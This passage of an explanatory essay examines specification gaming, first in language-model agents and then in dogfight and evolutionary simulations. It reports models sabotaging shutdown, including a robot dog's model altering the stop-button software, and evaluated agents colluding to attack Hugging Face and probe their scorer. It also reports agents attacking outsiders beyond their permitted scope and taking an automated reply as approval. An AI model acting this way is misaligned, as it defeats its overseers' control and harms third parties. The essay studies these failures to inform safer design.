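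Ambiguous instructions explain most of Palisade's results better than a wish to survive does. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the drone in Hamilton's story had no wish to survive either. It only had to rank an unfinished task above an order to stop. Military operators issue conflicting orders whenever plans change, and they will not always have time to explain how to comply and why. A clarification that works on one model can also fail on another, as Grok 4's 67 per cent result shows.

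Thorstad also objects that the task involved no significant harm, that it was only one task, and that after the clearer instructions the problem lay largely with a single model. He is disputing the claim that future systems will resist shutdown when their actions would lead to human extinction or something comparable, and he is right that a mathematics quiz offers little support for it. He does not expect sceptics to dispute that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, or that some later ones probably will unless developers intervene. The possibility of such resistance is already a reason to test a model before deciding whether to put it in charge of a drone.

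His point about a single model holds for the high rates but not for every failure. The news site ScienceAlert reports that 8 of the 13 models interfered with the shutdown at least once across 1,000 trials when they had no instruction about it, and that 6 still did when told to allow it. Whether one failure in a long series of trials is acceptable depends on how many times a fleet will receive the order to shut down and what happens when a vehicle ignores it.

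Behaviour also changes between versions of a model. Xataka On's *OpenAI Just Demonstrated That AI Systems No Longer Obey Unconditionally* reports results from an earlier Palisade series with 100 runs per model. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its shutdown 79 times when it was not told to allow shutdown and 7 times when it was. Every version of Claude, Gemini and Grok tested complied when given the instruction. Grok 4 later sabotaged shutdown more often than any other model tested under a similar instruction, so a good record for one version is weak evidence of how its successor will behave.

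Palisade Research then moved the test to a robot. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a language model used a robot dog's camera and movement commands to patrol a room. A large red button in the room was meant to shut the robot down at its next action. When the camera showed a person pressing the button, the model sometimes interfered, for example by changing the software that handled the shutdown. It interfered in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and in 52 of 100 simulated trials. Explicit instructions to allow the shutdown made interference rarer but did not eliminate it in simulation.

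The real robot resisted in three of ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Ten trials are too few to show whether it resisted less often than the simulated robot, but they show that the behaviour can occur in a physical robot as well as in simulation.

The robot could interfere only because the model had access to the software behind the button. Like a geofence on a weapon, a stop circuit that the model could not access would have worked whatever the model did.

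### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case was unscripted and occurred in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then allowed two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research to come in and investigate.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into software through a specified weakness. As proof, the agent retrieves a hidden piece of data, the "flag", and an automated scorer decides whether it has passed. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged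 more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which began on 11 July.

The benchmark's developers had unintentionally included some impossible tasks, in which the specified weakness could not be exploited. The first agents to look for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks. Like a drone in the story whose operator vetoes every target, they would earn nothing by following the rules, so almost any trick with a chance of success looked better.

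The agents worked out the flags within hours, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to check the record of each run as well and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of them therefore worked on general methods of deceiving or tampering with the evaluation. The attack on Hugging Face, an outside company, grew out of this work, and METR concludes that its main purpose seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked rather than to steal answers. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented such a check.

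This is specification gaming on a large scale. Unclear instructions are a less plausible explanation here than for Palisade's results, because METR found agents that recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway.

The circumstances were still unusual. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a highly capable internal research model operating under reduced safeguards. The agents' task was also hacking, so they already had the skills and tools to attack someone else. Similarly, an armed drone needs little extra effort to remove an obstacle, because attacking an operator or a tower takes the same weapons and manoeuvres as attacking a missile site.

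METR also found that some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments to produce information for the others. Testing one agent at a time would have missed this. Armed forces that plan to use drones in groups therefore have reason to test them in groups, even if each drone behaves well alone.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' written reasoning. Because the records were so long, the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. About 7 per cent of the evaluated records contained passages that the agents themselves had falsified, all on a small scale. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, but METR says it marked any removal that mattered to its conclusions. The break-in is not in dispute, but the counts are therefore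 approximate and the motive is inferred from what the agents wrote.

### Attacks outside the permitted scope

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident later that month. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

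The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised by this, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* quotes AISI's warning to read the incident "with caution and nuance". Willison's objection explains how the agents could reach outsiders, but not why they targeted outsiders in 10 runs and not in the other 112 runs of the same challenge.

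AISI ran its next test on a simulated internet, where an attack could not harm anyone. The filters were off in this test too. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it, and published the results on 28 September 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on targets outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 in none. A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people will install. Astra also created fake identities and used them to deceive the simulated developers.

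AISI then rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. Unclear wording may explain some of the 29.2 per cent, but it can't explain the attacks Astra completed after the instructions were rewritten.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither of the older models ever did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Any rule that requires approval can fail this way, without anyone forging a "yes", if the software that interprets the reply can treat a vague answer as consent. A weapon could avoid this by treating every reply except an explicit authorisation as a refusal.

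OpenAI came to a different view of the same model, describing Astra in its safety documentation as better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation built from more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket, a security company that sells protection against such attacks, cites an OpenAI count in which Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

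These findings can both be correct, because the tasks differ. AISI's headline figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on both willingness and skill. A weaker model might attempt just as many attacks and complete fewer. Because the findings disagree, one test can't certify that a model will stay in scope in every use. AISI and OpenAI both say that a model may have behaved differently because it recognised the test. If Astra resembles Claude in the blackmail experiment, recognising the test would have made AISI's rates too low, but nobody has established that it does.

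### Language models in drone command

The rates in these experiments don't show how often a flight-control policy like the Norwegian wingman's would go wrong, because such a policy has no instructions it could misread or supervisor it could blackmail. The United States is now developing software that receives a commander's words and passes orders to a group of drones, and the rates apply much more directly to software of that kind.

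In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a competition worth up to $100 million for an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator. ExecutiveGov's *DOW's Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes an interface that would turn a commander's intent, expressed through speech, text or touch, into machine action. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who led one of the organisations behind the contest, wanted commanders to state effects, limits, timing and priorities "through plain language". The aim is for one operator to direct a mixed fleet of vehicles built by different companies and never designed to work together.

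The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI voice technology picked for Pentagon's drone swarm competition* (2026) reports that at least two of the successful entries included an OpenAI model. People familiar with the plans said that the model would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or choose targets. The model would be open-source and less advanced than those in AISI's tests. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI, which makes Grok, are also competing and are reportedly working on the entire project. The contest's later phases include finding and engaging targets.

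The Decoder also reports that several defence officials have argued for limiting generative AI to translation and not letting it control the drones' behaviour. The experiments support that distinction. Every agent that removed an obstacle had a goal to pursue, tools to act with and usually several steps in which to use them. A model that converts one sentence into one set of coordinates and then stops has little opportunity to remove an obstacle. It can still make ordinary mistakes. If a commander says to stay well away from a village, the model has to choose a distance, and if it chooses badly, the drones will follow the wrong boundary.

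Keeping a model in the translator's role may be difficult. The Los Angeles Times reports that an entry led by the defence contractor Applied Intuition contains a diagram placing OpenAI's software between the human operator and the machine, in a part labelled "Orchestrator". If two drones drop out halfway through a mission, someone has to assign their targets to the others, and an operator with a large fleet and little time will want the software to do it. A model that monitors the results and issues new orders until the mission is complete is doing more than translating, and is working in the same way as the agents in the experiments.

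If the order to stop travels through the same model as every other command, the model has to interpret it while an earlier order is still unfinished. Palisade created this conflict with its mathematics problems. A separate stop signal sent straight to each vehicle would avoid the problem, provided the model cannot block or alter it.

The competition was still running in November 2026. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) relays the department's announcement that the programme had advanced and that the evaluation focused on how easily operators can task, manage and understand many kinds of vehicle. ExecutiveGov adds that the evaluators use live testing and consider whether each entry reduces the operator's workload, and that the department will publish the results after the contest. A low workload is a good sign only if the software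 also stays within its limits when the operator isn't watching closely. To measure that, the evaluators would have to give the software missions it cannot complete within the rules, countermand orders halfway through, and count how often it obeys.

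## How the choice of rewards shaped AI tactics in simulated dogfights

Designers convey their goals to flight-control software mainly through its reward function. The AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest between AI pilots in 2019 and 2020, show the link between reward and tactics unusually clearly because one of the leading teams published its reward formulas and described how its agent fought.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, organised the AlphaDogfight Trials as a first step towards AI that fighter pilots would trust. Eight teams, including a university research institute, several small companies and Lockheed Martin, wrote software to fly a simulated F-16 in one-on-one dogfights. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022), by DeMay, White and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), describes the contest from the organisers' side. APL built the simulator and wrote practice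 opponents. The teams fought these opponents in November 2019 and January 2020, then each other in May 2020. A three-day public final followed in August.

Dogfights are rare in modern war. DARPA's programme manager, Colonel Daniel Javorsek, thought them "probably less likely in the future" but useful as a gateway to harder missions, such as suppressing air defences (Trevithick, 2020, *AI Claims "Flawless Victory" Going Undefeated In Digital Dogfight*).

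### A gun that ignored direction

The simulator had no shells. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, 2° wide and reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet. Pope, Ide and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*, who built Lockheed Martin's agent, give the damage per second at a distance of *d* feet as

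damage = (3000 − d) / 2500.

The damage rate was 1.0 at 500 feet, 0.4 at 2,000 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. Close shots therefore did the most damage, but they required the most precise flying because the cone was only 17 feet across at 500 feet, compared with about 105 feet at its far end. An aircraft lost if its health reached zero or it flew below 1,000 feet. If neither happened within 300 seconds, the fight was a draw. Pope and colleagues do not mention any penalty for a collision.

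The damage formula depends only on distance, so a shot from in front of the opponent does as much damage as one from behind, although an attacker in front may also be in the opponent's sights. Closing head-on also brings the attacker quickly into the range where damage is highest. If two aircraft approach at a steady speed and the attacker keeps its nose on the target, three-quarters of the damage comes in the second half of the approach, between 1,750 and 500 feet, including 23 per cent in the last 300 feet.

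### Lockheed Martin's three policies

An untrained agent would almost never keep its nose pointed within one degree of a manoeuvring aircraft, so the simulator's own score would give it almost nothing to learn from. The Norwegian wingman's designers had faced the same problem and chosen a reward that rose gradually with proximity. Lockheed's team used reward shaping on a larger scale and asked fighter pilots what good flying looks like.

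Their agent discounted future rewards steeply. It made 50 decisions a second with a discount factor of 0.99 per decision, so a reward five seconds away counted for about 8 per cent of an immediate one, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. The reward for using the gun would therefore give almost no credit to a turn that led to a clear shot ten seconds later, so the designers rewarded good positions directly.

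The system used three separately trained policies, each able to fight a whole engagement. The *control-zone* policy manoeuvred to get and stay behind the opponent, in the region where the opponent cannot shake off its pursuer. The *aggressive shooter* sought close, damaging shots, and the *conservative shooter* sought any position from which it could keep scoring. A fourth network, the *selector*, chose ten times a second which of the three controlled the aircraft. The three policies took up to a month each to train, and the selector took up to a week.

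Two angles describe the geometry. The track angle runs from the agent's nose to the opponent, so it is 0° when the agent points straight at its target. The adverse angle runs from the opponent's tail to the agent, so it is 0° when the agent is directly behind and 180° when it is directly in front. Dividing each by 180 gives θ for the track angle and φ for the adverse angle, both between 0 and 1. The control-zone policy's position term is

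r = (θ − 2)·S(φ) − θ + 1, with S(φ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−18(φ − 0.5))).

S rises smoothly from about 0 behind the opponent to about 1 in front. Behind the opponent, r is about 1 − θ, so an agent pointing at its target earns about +1. In front, θ cancels out, and the agent gets about −1 from this term whichever way it points.

The two shooters had a different term in its place:

r = −θ^(4/9).

This reward does not depend on φ, the adverse angle, so an agent that points straight at its opponent scores 0 whether it attacks from behind or head-on. Pope and colleagues report that, as a result, the shooters learned to "attack from all sides, including head on". The exponent increases the penalty for small aiming errors, which suits a gun with a 2° cone. Being 1° off loses about 0.10 points, compared with 0.006 if the penalty were proportional to the angle.

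Besides the position term in each reward, the agent earned points for having the opponent in its sights and lost points for being in the opponent's sights. The table adds up all these terms for an agent 1,500 feet from its opponent with its gun on target, but leaves out the small bonus that the control-zone policy earned for closing in from behind.

| Position of the agent | Damage it does per second | Control-zone policy, points per step | Conservative shooter, points per step |
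|---|---|---|---|
| Directly behind | 0.6 | +4 | +3 |
| In front, 5° off the opponent's nose | 0.6 | +2 | +3 |
| Exactly nose to nose | 0.6 | −1 | 0 |

The penalty for being in the opponent's sights applies only within about 2° of the opponent's nose. A shooter attacking from slightly to one side of the nose therefore earns as much as one attacking from behind, and it reaches its position much sooner. The control-zone policy earns twice as much from behind as it does from slightly to one side of the nose.

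As printed, two of the formulas contradict their descriptions. Pope and colleagues describe the term for being in the opponent's sights as a penalty, but the formula puts a minus sign in front of a factor that is already negative, which makes it a bonus. Another term is meant to penalize getting too close to an opponent from behind, but its formula penalizes staying far away. The table follows the descriptions because the formulas are probably misprints; an agent trained to seek out the opponent's gun is unlikely to have finished second. A single wrong sign in a reward formula could easily reverse what an agent learns.

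### How the preference for attacking from behind disappeared

The selector decided which policy flew the aircraft, so its reward mattered more than the policies' own rewards. In the first six versions of the agent, the selector's reward included a penalty based on the adverse angle, which favoured positions behind the opponent. Lockheed's team dropped that penalty from the seventh version on and, in all of those versions except the tenth, penalised the track angle instead. The selector could still choose the control-zone policy, but its own reward no longer favoured positions behind the opponent over positions in front of it.

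The change came with better results. Pope and colleagues tested every version in 300 simulated fights, 100 against each of three opponents, and subtracted losses from wins. The sixth version scored 95 and the seventh 111. A later version, 9b, scored 134 and went to the final. The seventh version also gained a third policy to choose from, so the new reward may not explain all of the improvement. But a team that keeps whatever wins more simulated fights will tend to drop any preference that the simulator does not reward, which in this case included attacking from behind.

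Pope and colleagues wanted the selector's reward to resemble the simulator's damage formula, so that the agent would learn strategies in line with the official score. This is normally good practice, but it also meant that the agent was unlikely to prioritize anything the official score left out.

### Why Lockheed's agent broke off at 800 feet

In the final, Lockheed's agent lost 16–4 to one built by Heron Systems. The first exchange, in which both aircraft flew nose to nose and fired, decided most of the fights. Pope and colleagues noticed that their agent seemed to stop attacking inside 800 feet and manoeuvre for the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking. Lockheed's agent usually did not survive, and the winner often had only a little health left.

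The team suspects a shortcut it took in training. Fights tended to end soon after the first hit, which left few examples of shooting to learn from, so the team gave both aircraft ten times their normal health. An agent trained that way learns that one pass seldom decides a fight and that it is worth being in a good position for the next. The team also left the opponent's health out of the agent's observations, so the agent could not tell when one more second of shooting would win.

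The reward formula suggests another cause. Lockheed multiplied the points for a shot by a factor that fades out at short range:

1 / (1 + e^(−(d − 1000)/50)).

At 1,500 feet this factor is almost exactly 1. It falls to 0.5 at 1,000 feet and to only 0.018 at 800 feet. The simulator's damage rate at 800 feet is 0.88, close to its maximum, but the training reward for doing that damage was close to zero. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights did not shrink in the same way. Nose to nose at 800 feet, the selector gained 0.09 points per step for its own shot and lost 5 for the opponent's, whereas at 1,500 feet it gained 5 and lost 5. The reward therefore encouraged breaking off at about 800 feet, even without the extra health.

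An agent that stops shooting there gives up the last 23 per cent of the damage available in a head-on pass, which could easily decide fights that the opponent survived with little health left. Pope and colleagues did not retrain the agent with either feature changed, so the two causes are hard to separate.

The same formulas also rewarded slow kills more than quick ones. Between about 1,000 and 2,900 feet, the conservative shooter earned a flat 3 points per step for having the opponent in its sights, but it did three times as much damage per second at 1,500 feet as at 2,500. Destroying an opponent from 2,500 feet therefore took three times as long and earned three times as many points. The aggressive shooter's reward rose at close range to correct for this, but it still earned about twice as much for the same damage at 2,500 feet as at 1,500. Discounting future rewards reduces the advantage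 of slow kills, as does the chance that the opponent escapes.

Pope and colleagues did not test whether their agent learned to hang back for this reason. Its record in the final is consistent with that explanation, since it landed 7 per cent more shots than Heron's agent but from farther away on average, so each shot did less damage. If the incentive had this effect, it was an undramatic case of specification gaming, in which the agent collected points for shooting even though it lost the fight.

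### Heron's head-on attacks

The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported that Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, flew straight at it while firing, and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. The agent destroyed other AI-flown aircraft 213 times and lost 16 times. DeMay and colleagues call its aggressive and accurate forward gun attacks the key to its success.

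On the last day the agent won all five rounds against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset. Banger had watched the earlier matches and tried to evade the opening attack, but he survived it only in the fifth round, by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight. According to the Center for Public Integrity, he never fired a shot. Lockheed's agent also beat a weapons instructor pilot 5–0. Pope and colleagues describe it taking aggressive shots from head-on and from the side.

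Human pilots are not allowed to practise such attacks. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI11-214* (2020, amended 2021) sets a minimum distance of 500 feet between aircraft in most air-to-air training. It also requires attackers to stop shooting in any gun attack "exceeding 135 degrees aspect inside 9,000 feet". Pilots measure aspect from the target's tail, as Lockheed measured the adverse angle, so the rule excludes gun attacks from within 45° of the opponent's nose. The simulated gun had a range of only 3,000 feet, so every such shot in the trials would have broken the rule. *AFMAN11-214* (2022), which replaced *AFI11-214*, keeps both limits.

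The Navy has similar rules. Under a training brief from CNATRA, its air training command, pilots may not make head-on gun attacks and must break off every gun attack at 1,000 feet so that they pass at least 500 feet apart. According to a Navy training manual, pilots keep out of the area around the opponent's nose because of the risk of a mid-air collision. Lockheed's gun reward had fallen to half at the same 1,000 feet, though Pope and colleagues do not explain the choice.

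These rules protect people in practice fights, so a tactic that breaks them is not necessarily a bad one. The U.S. Navy's *Air Combat Maneuvering* describes the 500-foot bubble as a safety rule for training and adds that in the real world a pilot has to consider the adversary. Its example is a head-on pass against an opponent whose weapons can hit from the front. A pilot who keeps his distance in such a pass may get shot.

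Heron's agent arguably did nothing improper. DARPA's rules allowed forward attacks, the damage formula rewarded them, and all eight teams had the same formula. An engineer who read the formula carefully could have recommended the tactic without any machine learning. Banger knew to expect these attacks and was free to use them too.

However, the score left out several things that would matter in a real fight. As the Center for Public Integrity pointed out, a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly through the wreckage and lose an engine. The score treated a win with almost no health left the same as an undamaged one. Both agents also received their opponent's exact position and speed, which no real sensor would provide.

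The value of the tactic also depends on whether the aircraft has a pilot on board. Heron's agent lost one fight in five against Lockheed's, and about 7 per cent of its decided fights against AI opponents overall. With a pilot on board, a one-in-five chance of being shot down is a terrible risk to take for a victory. An air force might accept that risk for a cheap drone. Peter Singer, an analyst at the think tank New America, told the Center for Public Integrity that AI pilots could be particularly useful as sacrificial aircraft that absorb enemy fire. The score did not distinguish between crewed and uncrewed aircraft, so the agent could not learn to do so.

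Whether this tactic counts as specification gaming depends on what the trials were for. It was a good way to win under the published rules. But DeMay and colleagues write that DARPA wanted to find out whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, the turning and positioning that student pilots practise. Heron's agent won four of its five fights against Banger in the opening passes, before much of that manoeuvring could take place. The 5–0 score is strong evidence that the agent could aim, but much weaker evidence that it could outmanoeuvre an expert. The tactic therefore defeated part of the trials' purpose because of a fault in the scoring rules.

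The link between training rewards and tactics is less certain for Heron than for Lockheed. DeMay and colleagues describe how Heron's agent flew but do not give its reward function. The agent may have learned to attack head-on from the official score alone, or its designers may have encouraged it to.

Pope and colleagues argue that their agent could make a trustworthy wingman where self-preservation is paramount and aggressive nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible. Its retreat at 800 feet offers some support, but the same agent took head-on shots at a human pilot. By their own account, its caution at close range was probably an accident of training, so it may disappear the next time somebody retrains the policy.

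### Helping an agent learn without changing its goal

Based on their work on the trials, DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping, which gives an agent frequent feedback, tends to encourage behaviour that is unintended or "not in the spirit of the game". They say it also makes the best strategy harder to find, because the designer has already prescribed part of the solution. Both criticisms apply to Lockheed's fading gun reward.

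DeMay and colleagues recommend *curriculum learning* as an alternative to reward shaping, which they say a well-designed curriculum can make unnecessary. In curriculum learning, an agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves through harder ones until it reaches the full task. APL combined this with self-play. Its newest agent fought earlier copies of itself, facing the more skilled copies more often, and moved to the next stage once it won often enough. The early stages were easy enough to win by luck, so the designers could leave the reward unchanged.

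Lockheed's team also used a curriculum. Its agents first fought simple scripted opponents and moved on to harder ones after winning more than half of their fights. From then on, the program chose opponents based on recent results, so the agents spent less time fighting those they could already beat. The curriculum did not prevent the effects of the shaped reward, because the team used both.

Dropping the shaping also had a drawback. For version 10, the team trained the selector on the gun terms alone, with no penalty for pointing away from the opponent or flying too low. That version scored 91, compared with 119 and 126 for two later versions that used the same three policies and restored the penalties. The later versions also practised from a different mix of starting positions, so the penalties may not account for the whole difference. Still, the result helps explain why designers keep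 shaping rewards despite the risks.

A mathematical result offers a way to keep the benefit. Ng, Harada and Russell proved it in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), which Pope and colleagues cite. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that says how promising each situation is. At every step the agent receives its ordinary reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the situation before the step, s′ the situation after it, and γ the discount factor. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising situation and pays the gain back if it loses the position.

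Over a whole fight, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels with the −γΦ(s₁) in the next, and later terms cancel in the same way. If Φ is zero once the fight is over, the sum reduces to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the fight started. Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so whichever policy was best before is still best.

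Lockheed's position term could serve as the potential. An agent that moved from the opponent's nose to its tail would gain about 2 points once, earn nothing more for staying there, and lose the points if the opponent reversed their positions. Under the reward Lockheed used, an agent sitting behind its opponent earned a point at every step, or 3,000 points a minute before discounting, whether or not it fired.

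This approach would also remove the extra reward for slow kills, provided that the ordinary reward was for damage done. Destroying an opponent takes the same amount of damage from any distance, so a slow kill would bring no more reward than a quick one, and discounting would make it worth less. However, the theorem applies only to the best possible policy, which a limited training run may not find, and a badly chosen potential can still mislead an agent for a long time.

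Curriculum learning changes the order in which an agent practises the parts of a task, and potential-based shaping changes how quickly it gets feedback. Neither changes the final score the agent is working towards, so neither can correct a wrong objective. If flying at the opponent's nose is the best way to win under the simulator's damage formula, an agent trained by either method should end up doing so, and better training makes this more likely.

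To discourage the tactic, the organisers would have had to change what counted as winning. They could have made forward gun attacks do no damage, as the Air Force's training rule would suggest, or counted any pass within 500 feet as a loss for the aircraft that caused it. Deducting a few points for a close pass would have been less reliable because, as in Hamilton's story, a large enough gain can outweigh a penalty.

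Each of these changes has side effects. If forward shots did no damage, an agent would learn that it can safely fly straight at an enemy's gun, and doing so in a real fight would be dangerous. A rule about close passes needs a way to decide who caused them, or a losing agent could steer at its opponent to spoil the result. Designers would have to test the new rule for unwanted tactics, as they did the old one.

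### Finding unwanted tactics before the final

Pope and colleagues judged their agents by tracking wins and losses against each opponent separately and recording how each fight ended, rather than relying on the training reward. If one opponent often lured an agent into the ground, for example, they knew the agent needed a policy that flew better at low altitude. Experts, including a former pilot and an Air Force officer, also watched recordings of some fights, and the team adjusted the rewards based on what they saw.

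These checks are good at finding an agent that scores well in training and then loses, but much less useful for finding one that wins in the wrong way. Of version 9b's 191 wins in testing, 183 came from gunfire and 8 from opponents hitting the altitude limit. This breakdown counts a win from 100 feet away the same as a win from behind, so it does not show how many of the 183 involved a near-collision.

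The missing information would have been easy to collect. The simulator already output the distance between the aircraft, and Lockheed's rewards already used the adverse angle. A few lines of code could have counted the shots taken at more than 135° and the passes closer than 500 feet, and compared the totals for different versions of the agent. Someone has to think of the relevant rule first, but armed forces have already written down many of theirs. Designers could use Air Force training rules as a list of behaviors to count, even when they do not want to forbid them.

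Early tests can miss unwanted behaviour because it may appear suddenly as an agent improves. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of differing ability on deliberately flawed rewards. The more capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and lower on the intended one, and in some cases behaviour changed abruptly once ability passed a certain level.

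In a simulated dogfight with guns, an agent's tactics could easily change once its aim passes a certain threshold. An agent that cannot keep its nose pointed within a degree of an oncoming aircraft gains nothing from a head-on pass and exposes itself to return fire, so training will discourage it. Once the agent's aim is good enough, the same pass becomes the quickest way to win. A reviewer who had approved the less accurate version would have seen no sign of the tactic. This is a reason to repeat all the checks after every substantial round of training, even one that seems only to have improved the agent's aim.

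Pan and colleagues also proposed comparing a new policy's choices with those of a trusted policy. For a dogfighting agent, the trusted policy might be one trained under the Air Force's rules. An experienced pilot could use large differences between the two to decide which recordings to watch, though the differences would not prove that anything was wrong, since a better policy would also make different choices.

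Evaluators can also change the rules after training. If Heron's agent had flown another five rounds with no damage for forward attacks on either side, it would have had to win by getting behind Banger. Winning those rounds would have shown skill in manoeuvring, while losing them because it kept flying at his nose would have shown how much the 5–0 result depended on the damage formula.

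## Errors and omissions in a simulator that training exploits

The damage formula in the dogfight trials was a published rule. A simulator also contains a lot of code that people don't usually think of as rules, such as the code that determines how it rounds numbers and how often it checks for collisions. An agent's score depends on this code too, so training reinforces behavior that raises the score, whether that behavior relies on accurate physics or on a programming mistake.

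Training covers far more situations than human testers do, since testers mostly try those they expect to matter. Suppose a fault affects one decision in a million, at random. A tester who tries a thousand decisions has a 0.1 per cent chance of triggering it. The Norwegian wingman, which made four million decisions in training, would have about a 98 per cent chance. Lockheed Martin's agent could make 15,000 decisions in a five-minute fight, and it trained over tens of thousands of fights. A tester who saw the fault once might dismiss it as a glitch, but if it raises the score, the training algorithm makes the action that triggered it more likely, so the fault occurs more often in the next round of training.

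Many of the best-documented cases come from evolutionary search, a relative of reinforcement learning. The program scores a population of candidate designs, then makes slightly altered copies of the best ones and scores those. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 first-hand accounts from researchers. They picked the accounts from 90 submissions for their interest, so the collection shows how varied the faults are but not how common.

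### Forces too large to store

One of these researchers, Robert Feldt, worked in 1997 on software for stopping aircraft on a carrier. The aircraft's hook catches a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt's score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the hook, the cable and the pilot. He expected a long search, but nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

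Feldt could find no error in the search program, so he suspected the simulator's physics. The simulator had limited space to store the force on the aircraft, and a number that was too large rolled over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after its highest reading. The evolved programs produced forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded them as zero, which counted as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt was already rewarding the right outcome, so a better reward would not have helped.

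Feldt caught the fault because success came suspiciously early on a problem he thought was hard. He would probably have missed an error that improved the score by 5 per cent. Engineers can guard against this mistake by making the simulator stop whenever a value exceeds what it can store. Feldt later proposed using evolutionary search to find software bugs.

Other numerical errors build up gradually. In the 1990s Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures that swam in simulated water. His simulator advanced in short time steps using the Euler method, which treats speed and force as constant during each step. The error is easy to calculate for a weight bouncing on a spring without friction, which should keep the same energy forever. The Euler method multiplies its energy at every step by

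1 + (ωh)²

where h is the length of the step and ω measures how fast the weight oscillates. If ωh is 0.01, the weight gains 0.01 per cent per step. If it bounces ten times as fast, it gains 1 per cent. Lehman and colleagues report that some of Sims's creatures learned to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the false energy drove them through the water at impossible speeds.

In a later experiment with simulated soft robots, the program saved computing time by using longer time steps for robots made of fewer cells, so a robot's design affected how accurately it was simulated. Evolution produced robots of only a few cells, whose undersides sank into the ground between steps. The program then pushed them out, which made them drift along. A military simulator that models some vehicles in less detail to save time could have a similar weakness if an agent's actions affect the level of detail.

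After Sims repaired his simulator, his creatures evolved realistic ways of moving, but repairs do not always solve the problem. When William Punch and a group of physicists used a program to search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, it put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but the next result violated a different physical law, and they gave up on the collaboration.

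### A wargame with holes in its rules

A simulator's code can work exactly as its programmers intended and still leave out something important. Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, warned that a program that learns from a simulator is "trapped in whatever world the simulation defined". For example, if the simulator contains only Newton's physics, the program can't discover relativity, however many experiments it runs.

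Lenat's own program, EURISKO, had by then won a wargame tournament with fleets that its human opponents found bizarre. In the game, Traveller, each player designed a fleet of warships on a budget of a trillion credits. Johnson (1984) interviewed Lenat and reports in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* that the program fought some 10,000 simulated battles, revising its designs and its rules of thumb as it went. Lenat, who checked the results each morning and removed mistakes, gave himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win.

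Most players at the 1981 tournament entered fleets of about 20 agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first battle it lost 50 ships and destroyed 19 of its opponent's 20. The fleet also included a tiny, unarmed boat that was almost impossible to hit, so an enemy could destroy every other ship and still not finish the battle.

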